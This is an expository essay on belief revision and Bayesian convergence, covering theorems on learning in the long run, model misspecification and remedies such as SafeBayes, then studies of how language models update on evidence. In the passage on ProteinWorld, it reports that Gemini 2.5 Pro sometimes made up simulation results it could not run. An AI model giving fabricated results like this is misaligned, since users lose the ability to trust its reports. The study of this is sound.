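Under *framing bias*, the agent takes an observation to be more specific than it is, such as hearing "only A leaks" instead of "A leaks". If both valves leak, conditioning then deletes the true world. If the list is finite and denials are observable, lexicographic revision recovers once the misreadings stop and every true observation has come in again. If the agent can observe only drips, it may not recover. An agent in world *a* that once takes "A leaks" to mean "both leak" moves *c* to the top, and no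 later drip from A will move it down.

Under *anchoring bias*, the agent considers only the most plausible worlds that fit the evidence. If several tie, it picks one at random and ranks it first. Anchored conditioning also deletes all the other worlds, so the agent can't recover from a wrong pick. The biased methods generally did worse than the unbiased ones, but anchoring improved minimal revision.

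In a further experiment, each agent had a budget of at most 100, which halved with every revision. The agent had to stop when the budget fell below 1, so it could revise at most seven times. Here the anchored versions did better than the unbiased ones, and minimal revision gained most. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk conclude that anchoring can be a useful shortcut when resources are scarce.

This is at least partly due to how the simulation counts successes. Suppose the budget runs out when *a* and *c* are tied at the top and one of them is true. An agent that suspends judgment fails because it has not named the true world. An agent that picks one at random succeeds half the time, and a wrong pick counts as a failure just as suspending judgment does. If a true belief earned 1 point and a false one lost 3, as in the scoring argument for a threshold of 0.75, the random pick would have an expected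 score of −1, and the agent would do better to suspend judgment.

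## What Bayesian conditioning guarantees after finitely many observations

An agent that only ranks worlds can never rule out a leak at B while B stays dry. An agent with probabilities can do better if it has an opinion about how often each valve drips. Suppose again that if both valves leak, each drip is equally likely to come from either. Ten drips from A and none from B then lower the odds of *c* (both leak) against *a* (only A leaks) from 2:5 to 1:2,560. The agent never becomes certain, but its doubt shrinks towards zero as this pattern continues. Two classical theorems show that this kind of convergence holds more generally, but neither tells us how many observations it takes.

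### Two theorems about the long run

Joseph Doob published the first of these results in 1949. In the version that *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) sets out, the agent has a prior (its starting probabilities) over a set of hypotheses. Each hypothesis fixes the chances for a single observation, and the observations are independent draws from the true one. The hypotheses must be *identifiable*, meaning that no two give the same chances. The result also requires some technical conditions, which ordinary problems meet. Under these conditions, the agent's *posterior* (its probabilities after conditioning) concentrates on the true hypothesis with prior probability 1.

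"With prior probability 1" allows exceptions if the agent gave them a total probability of 0. For the valves there are none, since all three worlds start with a positive probability. But an agent that begins certain of a single hypothesis also satisfies the theorem, and it will be wrong forever if any other hypothesis is true. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, defends the theorem as an easy way to show that a method works almost everywhere in many practical models. He agrees with critics that it doesn't show whether a given hypothesis is among the exceptions.

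David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the second theorem, which concerns two agents who see the same data, in 1962. Suppose the first agent gives positive probability to every event that the second does, a condition called *absolute continuity*. Then the second agent must be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities for any event, including events in the infinite future, shrinks to zero. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is also essentially necessary.

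The condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin lands heads exactly 60% of the time, and another spreads its probability evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. If the first agent is right, they will come to agree about the next toss. But the second gives probability 0 to a long-run rate of exactly 60%, no matter how many tosses it sees, so their opinions never merge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) adds that the theorem, on its usual Bayesian reading, describes only what a Bayesian believes and doesn't connect those beliefs with reality.

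Neither theorem limits the error after a given number of observations. Doob's conditions allow a prior of one in a trillion on the truth as well as a prior of one half, so for any number of observations, some allowed prior is so small that the posterior is still close to zero. Similarly, two agents whose priors are far enough apart can still disagree widely after that many observations.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

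*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) turns this kind of theorem into an objection ("orgulity" is an old word for pride). Suppose an inspector records every day whether valve B drips, and the agent wants to know whether B will ever stop dripping for good, which no finite record can settle. The agent succeeds if its probability that B stops for good eventually stays at or above one half when B does stop for good, and eventually stays below one half when B does not.

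No prior succeeds on every possible record. An agent is *open-minded* if, whatever the record so far, some continuation would raise its probability that B has stopped to one half or more and another would bring it below one half. For any such agent, there is a record that makes it alternate forever between thinking B has stopped and doubting it. An agent that isn't open-minded will, after some finite record, reach a verdict that no later evidence can change, and that verdict is wrong on some continuations.

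For open-minded agents, the failures even outnumber the successes, in a sense that mathematicians use for infinite sets. The successes form a *meagre* set, one made up of countably many pieces that are each full of gaps. Yet a convergence theorem applies here too, and it implies that the agent gives its failures a total probability of 0. Belot objects that a Bayesian isn't allowed to think that it might fail. The failures themselves don't count against Bayesians, because Belot accepts that any other method would fail as well.

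In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski and colleagues (2018) dispute this measure of size, arguing that Belot's topological conditions demand extreme opinions about long-run frequencies. On a typical record, in Belot's sense, the proportion of days with a drip swings forever between nearly 0 and nearly 1, and few people would want to be confident of that in advance. *Pride and Probability* finds that success is typical, even by the topological standard, for several natural classes of questions, but that every sufficiently complex class contains questions for which it is not.

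Elga (2015) points out in *Bayesian humility* that the argument relies on countable additivity, the rule that probabilities add up even over an endless list of mutually exclusive propositions. Some Bayesians reject this rule. Suppose an agent gives probability 1/2 to "B never drips" and spreads the other half evenly over the possible days of the first drip. Each day then has probability 0, so a dry day rules out only something of probability 0. After any finite number of dry days, the agent still gives "never" a probability of 1/2. It therefore thinks there is an even chance that it will never learn the truth. But if B does drip, the agent has to respond to evidence to which it gave probability 0. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have since developed this reply further. Brian Weatherson accepts Belot's argument against agents with precise probabilities and concludes that "Rational Modesty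 Requires Imprecision", the title of his 2015 paper.

Pomatto and Sandroni (2018), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Inductive Inference*, distinguish doubt that data can show whether any universal law holds from doubt that data can show which law is true. They formulate axioms that characterise each kind of doubt. This moves the dispute from convergence itself to the principles behind it. That seems right, since someone who finds Belot's conclusion intolerable has to give up one of those principles.

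Huttegger (2015), in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, argues that most of the worry disappears if the theorems are read as making a much more modest claim, about learning from a large but finite number of observations. For any tolerance, there is a number of observations after which the agent expects with, say, 99% probability to be that close to the truth, while accepting that it may still be wrong. But that number depends on the prior, and the 99% is the agent's own estimate.

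### How long a prior lasts

A coin makes the dependence on the prior easy to calculate. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 against this hypothesis and in favour of a fair coin. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, each head multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In natural logarithms, a head adds 0.182 and a tail subtracts 0.223, so the average change per toss is

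$$0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8 \approx 0.0201.$$

The agent has to make up ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91, which takes about 343 tosses on average. The next table gives the corresponding figure for other priors and other coins, always against the hypothesis of a fair coin:

| Prior odds on the truth | Coin lands heads 75% | Coin lands heads 60% | Coin lands heads 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 18 | 114 | 11,500 |
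| 1 to 1,000 | 53 | 343 | 34,500 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 106 | 686 | 69,100 |

Making the prior odds against the true hypothesis a thousand times longer only doubles the number of tosses needed, from 343 to 686, because that number depends on the logarithm of the prior odds. A smaller difference between the hypotheses has a much larger effect. The average change in the log odds per toss, 0.0201 here, is the relative entropy between the two sets of chances, and for small differences it grows with the square of the difference.

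These are averages, and the odds in any one run depend a good deal on luck. If 206 of the first 343 tosses are heads, the odds are slightly better than even. With ten fewer heads, they are still about 1 to 53. The agent needs about 800 tosses to have a 95% chance of reaching at least even odds.

### A bound that holds on any data

The guarantees so far require one of the hypotheses to be true. Another guarantee holds however the data are generated, but it covers only the agent's predictions, not its beliefs about the hypotheses.

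If the agent gives probability $p$ to what then happens, its *logarithmic loss* is $-\ln p$. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing, and a confident mistake costs a lot. Because the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, the total loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the whole sequence in advance. For an agent with prior weights $w_h$ on a list of hypotheses, that probability is a weighted average, or *mixture*:

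$$\xi(x_1 \dots x_n) = \sum_h w_h\, h(x_1 \dots x_n).$$

*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives the derivation in two steps. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so $\xi(x_1 \dots x_n) \ge w_h\, h(x_1 \dots x_n)$ for every hypothesis $h$. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

$$-\ln \xi(x_1 \dots x_n) \;\le\; -\ln h(x_1 \dots x_n) + \ln \frac{1}{w_h}.$$

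The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis on its list by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the data and however many observations there are. The agent with the coin gave the 60% hypothesis a probability of 1/1,001, so its total loss can never exceed that hypothesis's by more than 6.91. After 10,000 tosses, that is less than 0.0007 per toss. An agent with 1,000 equally weighted hypotheses has almost the same bound relative to the best of them, even if somebody chooses the data to mislead it.

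If one of the hypotheses is true, the bound also limits how often the agent can be badly wrong. Suppose again that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Whenever the agent gives this hypothesis a probability below one half, its probability for heads is below 0.55, which adds at least 0.005 to its expected loss. The total is at most 6.91, so on average this can happen at no more than about 1,380 tosses in total. In *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, Hutter proves general results about how fast the mixture's predictions approach the true ones, and extends them to other kinds of loss. The bound doesn't determine which tosses the agent will predict badly, and they may come late if the hypotheses differ only in what they imply for later tosses.

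An agent can also predict well without identifying the true hypothesis. If it wrongly takes a 51% coin to be fair, it loses only 0.0002 per toss, so it can predict almost perfectly for tens of thousands of tosses while still considering the wrong hypothesis most probable. In an example from Belot, the agent never identifies the true hypothesis, because it can learn the coin's bias from heads and tails alone but not whether the coin is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The bound compares the agent only with the hypotheses on its list, so if they all predict badly, the agent may too.

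### A true hypothesis with probability 0

The bound gives no guarantee for a hypothesis with prior probability 0, since the logarithm of one over 0 is infinite. This matters when the hypotheses form a continuum, such as all the possible rates of a coin, because no prior can give each of them a positive probability. For a coin, the agent can still converge to the truth. David Freedman showed in 1963 that if each observation has finitely many possible outcomes, the agent will converge to the truth exactly when its prior gives a positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small.

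With infinitely many possible outcomes, that is no longer enough. Suppose the observation is the number of drips in an hour, with no upper limit, and the true chances of 0, 1, 2, … drips are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. The agent gives half its prior to a false hypothesis under which the chances fall more slowly (1/3, 2/9, 4/27, …). It divides the other half among capped versions of the truth, which keep the true proportions between outcomes but rule out more than $N$ drips an hour. The weight of each cap is proportional to $e^{-4^N}$, so high caps get almost no weight.

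The capped versions come arbitrarily close to the truth, so every neighbourhood of the truth has positive probability. But each new record number of drips rules out every cap below it. After 1,000 hours the record is typically around ten, and the caps that survive started with a weight of roughly $e^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. The likelihood of the false hypothesis is by then lower than that of the truth by a factor of only about $e^{118}$. The agent therefore becomes more certain of the false hypothesis as data accumulate.

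Freedman proved that the problem is general. For any two hypotheses about such a process, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the first (that is, has the first in its support) and yet leads the agent to the second when the first is true. Two years later he added that typical priors fail for typical truths, in the topological sense of "typical" that Belot uses. Doob's theorem still holds, because the agent gives these truths a total probability of 0. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) uses its title phrase for the worst of these cases, since an agent approaching certainty can't tell whether it is becoming certain of a truth or a falsehood.

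Some priors succeed for every truth in Freedman's problem, so his examples are a reason to choose the prior more carefully. According to *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016), these and later examples convinced many statisticians that Bayesian methods were unfit for problems with infinitely many dimensions, although they showed only that a condition was missing. Lorraine Schwartz had supplied a sufficient, though not necessary, condition in 1965. The agent must be able to tell the truth apart from its rivals and must give positive probability to the set of hypotheses within any given relative entropy of the truth. The capped versions don't meet this condition because they give probability zero to some possible outcomes, which makes their relative entropy from the truth infinite.

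Persi Diaconis and Freedman published further examples in 1986. Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, trace these to priors that give exponentially small probability to the hypotheses near the truth in relative entropy, as in the example of the drips. Their paper is about a different failure, where the prior gives enough probability to the hypotheses but none of them is true.

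### When every hypothesis is false

If none of the agent's hypotheses is true, its probabilities still tend to concentrate. Robert Berk showed in 1966 that under suitable conditions they concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth in relative entropy. Suppose the agent considers only a fair coin and a 60% coin, but the coin really lands heads 56% of the time. The log odds in favor of the 60% hypothesis rise by 0.0039 per toss on average, so odds that start at 1 to 1,000 become even after about 1,760 tosses. From then on the agent becomes more and more certain of the 60% hypothesis, although it is false. At a true rate of 55%, halfway between the two, the probabilities concentrate very slowly on the fair coin.

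Statisticians call such a list of hypotheses *misspecified*. In a review of the subject, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) observes that the assumed chances almost never exactly match how the data arose. When the number of unknowns is fixed and finite, more data reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally do not correct a misspecified model.

The agent also misjudges its own accuracy. Suppose a clerk enters every toss twice, and the agent takes the entries for independent tosses. Its estimate of the coin's rate is as good as before, but it thinks it has twice as much evidence as it does. A range that it expects to contain the true rate 95% of the time contains it only about 83% of the time, however many tosses there are.

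A common remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the *learning rate*:

$$P_\eta(h \mid x_1 \dots x_n) \;\propto\; P(h)\; h(x_1 \dots x_n)^{\eta}.$$

With $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary conditioning, and with $\eta = 0$ the agent learns nothing. For the clerk's double entries, $\eta = 1/2$ corrects the mistake exactly. The right value depends on how the model is wrong, and Jewson notes that a single learning rate usually can't give the right uncertainty for several unknowns at once.

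Another weakness is that the logarithm gives an enormous loss to any outcome to which a hypothesis assigns a probability near 0, so a single freak observation can change the result. In the extreme case, one false report eliminates the true world because the report's likelihood there is 0 and the loss is infinite. Statisticians have therefore tried hypotheses that assign more probability to outliers, and other measures of loss. Those other measures lead the agent to a different "best" false hypothesis, so it has to decide what it wants to use the hypothesis for.

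### Fifty accurate points that do harm

Grünwald and van Ommen used simulated data to test whether conditioning finds the best available hypothesis when all of them are false, as Berk's result is often taken to imply. In their main experiment, the agent predicts a quantity $Y$ from up to 50 variables without knowing how many of them matter. Under each hypothesis, $Y$ is a weighted sum of some of the variables plus random noise with the same variance everywhere. In fact, only four variables matter, each with a weight of 0.1.

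The experiment has two forms. In one, the noise really is the same everywhere, with a variance of 1/40. In the other, a fair coin is flipped for each data point. If it lands heads, $Y$ and all the variables are exactly 0, and if it lands tails, the point is an ordinary one but with a noise variance of 1/20. Both forms have the same average noise and the same best hypothesis on the list, which uses the four right variables. This hypothesis is closest in relative entropy and makes the smallest squared errors.

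When all the points were equally noisy, ordinary conditioning did very well. With the mixture of easy and noisy points, it favoured hypotheses with far too many variables and made poor, overconfident predictions. It recovered only with very large samples, and took much longer with 100 variables to choose from than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect, but haven't proved, that it would never recover with no limit on the number of variables.

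In a simpler and more striking version, the agent fits a curve to 100 points. The true curve is flat and about half the points lie exactly on it, yet the agent fits a wiggly curve. It does well if it ignores the exact points and uses only the noisy ones.

This doesn't contradict the bound on logarithmic loss. In the main experiment, the agent's averaged predictions were better by that measure than those of the best single hypothesis until it had seen about 100 points. An average can be accurate even when every hypothesis in it is wrong. For example, an agent that thinks a coin is equally likely to have a 20% or an 80% chance of heads will predict heads with 50% probability, which is exactly right if the coin is fair. In the experiment, the agent's many bad hypotheses agree with one another at zero, where half the data lie, and disagree elsewhere, so their average is confident at zero and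 vague elsewhere. This average matches the real noise as no single hypothesis can, so the agent has no reason to drop the bad hypotheses.

After about 90 points, the lead over the best hypothesis was so large that the agent's prior gave such a lead a probability below $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion. An agent that tracked this lead would know that something was wrong with its assumptions.

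Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, uses a learning rate below 1, which it chooses from the data by trying a series of values from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and measures how well the earlier points predict the next one. It uses the average loss of the individual hypotheses, not the loss of their averaged prediction, so bad hypotheses don't score well just because their average predicts well. In the curve-fitting example, it chose about 0.4. In the main experiment, it needed about twice as many points with the wrong model as with the right one, which is expected when half the points carry little information. When the model was right, it did slightly worse than ordinary conditioning. Choosing the learning rate in the usual Bayesian way did not work, because that again favors values that make the averaged prediction good.

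They acknowledge that their data were "evilly chosen", and several standard alternatives to Bayesian methods also had severe trouble with them. But they report that Rianne de Heide found the same overfitting in Seattle airport temperatures and London air pollution data. *Safe-Bayesian Generalized Linear Regression* (2019) proves that, for a wider family of models, suitable learning rates other than 1 lead to the best approximation, as long as extreme values are rare enough.

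### Staying uncertain on purpose

In *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) argue that if none of an agent's hypotheses can explain the data, the agent shouldn't become certain of one of them as more of the same data arrives. Their examples come from physics, where more measurements of the muon's magnetism don't make anyone surer of a theory that predicts the wrong value.

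Suppose valve A loses 2 litres on days when a pump is off and 8 litres on days when it is on, and the pump runs on half the days. The agent doesn't know about the pump, and each of its hypotheses is a single daily rate with errors of about a litre. Conditioning makes the agent certain that the rate is 5 litres a day, an amount the valve hardly ever loses.

To see where this comes from, note that conditioning chooses the weights $Q$ on the hypotheses that minimise

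$$\sum_h Q(h)\Big(-\sum_i \ln h(x_i)\Big) + D(Q \,\|\, P),$$

where $P$ is the prior and $D$ is relative entropy. The first term is the average loss of the hypotheses, and as data accumulate it outweighs the second. The smallest average comes from putting all the weight on the best single hypothesis. McLatchie and colleagues replace the first term with the loss of the averaged prediction:

$$-\sum_i \ln\Big(\sum_h Q(h)\, h(x_i)\Big) + D(Q \,\|\, P).$$

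For the leaking valve, this puts about half the weight near 2 litres and half near 8, and a longer record doesn't change that. If one hypothesis is true, the weights still concentrate on it.

This is nearly the opposite of SafeBayes, which is designed to avoid relying on hypotheses that predict well only in combination. An agent should use the combination if it wants to forecast tomorrow's loss, but not if it wants to find the best single rate or curve. Unlike conditioning, the new method has no simple rule for computing new weights from the present weights and one new observation, so the agent has to keep its whole record.

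An agent can also test its assumptions by comparing the results of the two methods. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) tries this on estimates of how fast seismic waves travel underground. The two methods gave almost identical results when the sensor locations in the model were correct, but clearly different results when they were wrong. In the second case, ordinary conditioning was overconfident near the sensors.

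## How language models update on evidence

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. It has no built-in update rule, but its answers change as people add evidence to its prompt. Researchers can compare these changes with those an update rule prescribes, and almost all of them use Bayesian conditioning as the rule.

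Each answer a language model gives depends on the whole conversation so far, which makes the model a learning method in the terms of learning theory. It doesn't keep a list of possible worlds, or a probability for each, from one observation to the next. Nothing in its design guarantees that the order of the evidence won't affect its answers or that old evidence will keep its full weight.

### What counts as a model's belief

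Suppose a researcher describes the two valves to a model, gives it the starting probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and adds the plumber's report that A leaks. The researcher can find out what the model now "believes" in several ways:

- ask it to state the probability that only A leaks;
- offer it three lettered answers and read off the probability it assigns to each letter as the next token;
- train a *probe*, a simple statistical model that predicts the right answer from the language model's internal activity.

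Different ways of measuring a language model's belief can give different results, and none obviously gives its true belief. *BASIL* (2025) uses "belief" only for the probabilities that a prompt elicits, and doesn't assume that they match anything inside the model.

The benchmark also depends on who supplies the starting probabilities. If the researcher does, the right answer after the report is 0.714. If the model supplies its own, say 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the consistent answer is 0.75, however odd those starting probabilities are. The second kind of test measures only whether the model's probabilities are consistent with each other.

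A model's measured belief may differ from the benchmark because of how the researcher elicits it. Models tend to favour certain positions in a list of answers, for example. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, cancel this preference by rotating the answers through all the positions and averaging. They showed seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 100 flips of a coin of unknown bias. After each flip, they asked the model to predict the next. An agent that starts with all biases equally likely should give heads a probability of $(1+h)/(2+n)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, which is about 0.73 after 15 heads in 20. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but the smaller models often stayed too close to one half and the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

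Samanta and colleagues call the second error over-updating, but the way the question is posed may partly explain it. If a coin lands heads 73% of the time, the best single prediction is always heads. A model that gives the answer "heads" a probability near 1 may therefore have a sensible estimate of the coin's bias and be choosing the best answer. The smaller models also sometimes gave visibly different predictions when they received the same flips in one prompt instead of a running conversation.

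A model's stated probabilities may not even be consistent with one another. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film's review score reaching 95%, and looked for Dutch books. For example, an agent that gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative will pay 1.10 for two bets that together return exactly 1. Unlike the Dutch book against planning to depart from conditioning, this kind requires no change of opinion over time. When they asked each question in a separate chat, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of error. Within a single chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. So speaking of a model's probabilities makes some sense within one conversation, but much less across conversations.

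### With and without written reasoning

Filbry and colleagues then compared models with an exact Bayesian reasoner in two settings. The first is the game of twenty questions, with 40 animals to guess. The Bayesian reasoner uses the model's own judgments of how likely each answer would be for each animal. The model also keeps adding new animals to its list during the game, which no rule in the theory allows.

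The second setting, ProteinWorld, has an external benchmark. A program generates eight classes of protein and six experiments, with made-up names so that the model can't rely on what it has read. The prompt contains the starting probabilities and the chances of every experimental result. After each experiment, the model gives new probabilities for the eight classes. Filbry and colleagues score these by their relative entropy from the exact probabilities, in the direction that gives the largest penalty for nearly ruling out a class that is still a real possibility.

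Five models answered without first writing out any reasoning, and after a few experiments their probabilities were all far from the exact ones. In ProteinWorld, the newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability. The older ones did no better than guessing. By the end, every model gave the truth at least 30 percentage points less probability than an exact Bayesian agent that chose its own experiments.

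Three of the models could also reason in writing before answering, which made their answers much better. In the simple version of ProteinWorld, their probabilities were almost exact however many experiments they had seen. They set up Bayes' theorem correctly, and their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. In the game of twenty questions, the best of the three, Gemma 4 31B, stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

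A harder version has no formula for the answer and requires a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but could not run it, and sometimes made up simulation results. When it could run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and came close to the exact answer.

These results show that a model can apply Bayes' theorem when the prompt supplies all the numbers. They are weaker evidence about ordinary questions, where the model has to come up with the numbers itself. The models did less well at twenty questions, which is closer to that case. But most of the models in these studies are much weaker than the strongest ones of late 2026, so their failures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

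### Updating over a long game

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) examines models' internal activity as well as their stated beliefs. Three open models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) played games with hidden information. In the simplest, the model repeatedly plays the same two-move game against an opponent whose strategy it has to work out.

In four of five comparisons, probes of the models' internal activity gave more accurate answers than the models did when asked. A simple predictor that used only the moves estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probes. But it was near chance on harder questions, so at least on those, the probes were detecting something the models had computed.

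To measure updating, Sobotka and colleagues use the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, from *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). Let $b_t(z)$ be the model's probability, after round $t$, that the opponent is of type $z$, and let $\pi_z(a_t)$ be the probability that such an opponent makes the move $a_t$. By the odds form of Bayes' theorem, an agent that conditions satisfies

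$$\log\frac{b_t(z)}{b_t(z')} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(z)}{b_{t-1}(z')} = \log\frac{\pi_z(a_t)}{\pi_{z'}(a_t)}.$$

The coefficient is the correlation between the two sides over many games. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 70% of the time and the other 40%. In every round, an A should add 0.56 to the log odds of the first type, and a B should subtract 0.69.

For the probed beliefs, the correlation fell below half its starting value by the tenth round of the repeated game, and by the third turn in a poker game and a game about finding an impostor. Correlation doesn't measure the size of the changes, since an agent that always moved half as far as it should would still have a correlation of 1. So Sobotka and colleagues also fitted a line to the changes. In the repeated game, Llama's slope started near 1 but later fell below it, so the model reacted too little to late evidence.

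Errors in the probes could explain some of the fall in correlation. An error of one percentage point hardly matters near 0.5, but between 0.98 and 0.99 it shifts the log odds by 0.70, more than a round of evidence does. Random errors of this kind wouldn't flatten the slope, but a probe that avoids extreme probabilities would. The probes read the model's activity before it has written anything, so these results don't conflict with the near-exact updating that Filbry and colleagues found with written reasoning.

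A model's actions may also suggest different beliefs from those a probe finds. In about 95% of the repeated games, the model would have earned more by playing the best reply to the belief the probe found. Someone who inferred the model's beliefs from its moves would therefore underestimate how much information it had.

### Drift without new evidence

As the example of the neighbour showed, an agent that conditions correctly can't expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction. Probability theorists call this the *martingale property*. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested language models for it on artificial tasks, and *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions.

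In one experiment, a model answered the same question repeatedly while seeing its earlier answers. Those answers contain no new evidence about the world, so if the model gives answer C a probability of 0.7, that probability may rise after it writes C and fall after it writes something else, but the average should stay at 0.7. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

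Putting a few answers from separate, ordinary queries into the prompt reduced the drift, as did training the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones. Both methods worked for Llama and for a second small model, OLMo 3 7B, and they worked best together.

The probabilities the model settled on were no better than its initial ones. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long run of repeated answers. With five ordinary answers in the prompt, its accuracy returned to 78%, so much of the problem may come from the unusual instruction to keep answering rather than from how the model handles evidence. Passing the test also proves little, since an agent that ignored all evidence would pass by never drifting.

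### Training on a Bayesian's answers

Another approach is to train a model on examples of good updating. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies models that Linlu Qiu and colleagues had trained to recommend flights. A traveller has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the traveller prefers.

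Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 2 9B on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and another on the traveller's true choices. The Bayesian assistant is sometimes wrong, especially in the early rounds, so the second copy had the more accurate examples. Yet the first learned to update better:

| Measure | Trained on the Bayesian's recommendations | Trained on true choices |
|---|---|---|
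| Agreement with the Bayesian assistant | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Agreement if an exact decision rule uses the model's probed beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy in following a belief inserted into the model's activity | 0.77 | 0.52 |

The untrained model agreed with the assistant about a third of the time, the rate expected by chance. The difference is likely because the true choice depends on preferences that the evidence hasn't yet revealed, while the Bayesian's recommendation depends only on the evidence.

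The second row distinguishes errors in forming beliefs from errors in using them. Applying an exact decision rule to the first copy's beliefs hardly improves on the model's own choices, so its remaining errors come mostly from its beliefs. The second copy has worse beliefs and uses them less well. For the last row, the researchers altered the model's internal activity to represent a particular preference and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should. A score of 0.5 is roughly chance, so the second copy seems to make little use of the beliefs the probe finds in it.

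Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested whether the first copy updates step by step, by blocking some of the paths along which information travels inside the model. Agreement fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when information could pass only from each round to the next. It fell only to 0.68 when the model could gather evidence from all the rounds at once but could not pass a running belief along. The model seems to do something closer to rereading the whole record than to revising its current state and discarding the data, though neither description fits well.

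### Signs of the other rules

No study appears to have tested a language model against minimal or lexicographic revision. The rules differ in whether the order of the evidence matters, whether new evidence displaces old, and whether the agent recovers from an error, and several studies have measured something close to these behaviours in language models.

Evidence is mixed on whether order affects how models update. Tsvilodub and colleagues shuffled the first four rounds of the flight task and found no significant change in either trained copy's agreement with the Bayesian assistant. But they compared averages, and a model could change many individual answers without changing its average score. In other tasks, order clearly matters. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) gave models the same data points in different orders and found that their final estimates could differ, while a standard Bayesian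 method always gave the same one. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, trace the effect to the positional encoding, the part of the network that marks each token's position in the text. They show that averaging a model's predictions over many orders brings them closer to a Bayesian's.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave models equal amounts of evidence for and against what they already believed. The models generally kept their original belief more often when the supporting evidence came first. This order effect fits neither of the rules that reorder worlds, because both give priority to the latest evidence. Paraphrases of a single document also shifted the models' beliefs about as much as separate documents did, whereas an agent that conditions on a report learns nothing from hearing it again.

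Sobotka and colleagues found that a probe could recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's activity much more easily than the moves in between. This isn't clearly an error, because an agent facing an opponent with a fixed strategy needs only the number of times each move occurred. It also differs from the forgetting that minimal revision causes, which depends on whether later evidence contradicts the agent's beliefs, regardless of the earlier evidence's position in the sequence. A better test for that kind of forgetting would be to give a model the red bird example and ask about the colour.

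*Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) reports an experiment on models that had adopted a false claim. When a user then simply asserted the truth, the models answered correctly in 108 of 115 cases. When the correction was also false, they answered correctly in only 24 of 115, even though the prompt also contained verified evidence for the truth. This looks like lexicographic revision, but minimal revision would also accept the latest claim. An agent that had conditioned on the first claim as certain could not have recovered.

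*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found, however, that models follow a false claim more often the more accurate its source is supposed to be, and are especially swayed by what looks like output from a lookup tool. This is closer to conditioning on the fact that someone made a report than to lexicographic revision. One could distinguish the two by giving a model many independent reports that A leaks, then one equally reliable denial. The denial would prevail only under lexicographic revision.

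### Network training as belief revision

A neural network also changes during training, when a program adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl* (Aravanis, 2025) describes this process with lexicographic revision. The result covers *binary* networks, whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output is rounded to 0 or 1. Each combination of inputs is a possible world, and the network's "belief" is that the true world is one for which it outputs 1.

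Lexicographic revision alone isn't enough, because training may also make the network accept more worlds than before. Aravanis therefore follows each revision with a *moderate contraction*, the counterpart of lexicographic revision. A contraction gives up a belief without adopting its opposite. To do this, the agent keeps the worlds it already considers most plausible and adds the most plausible worlds where the belief is false.

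Suppose one training step changes the accepted worlds from {*a*, *b*} to {*b*, *c*}. The agent first revises by {*b*}, which leaves *b* as the single most plausible world. It then gives up the belief that *c* is not the actual world, which makes *c* as plausible as *b*.

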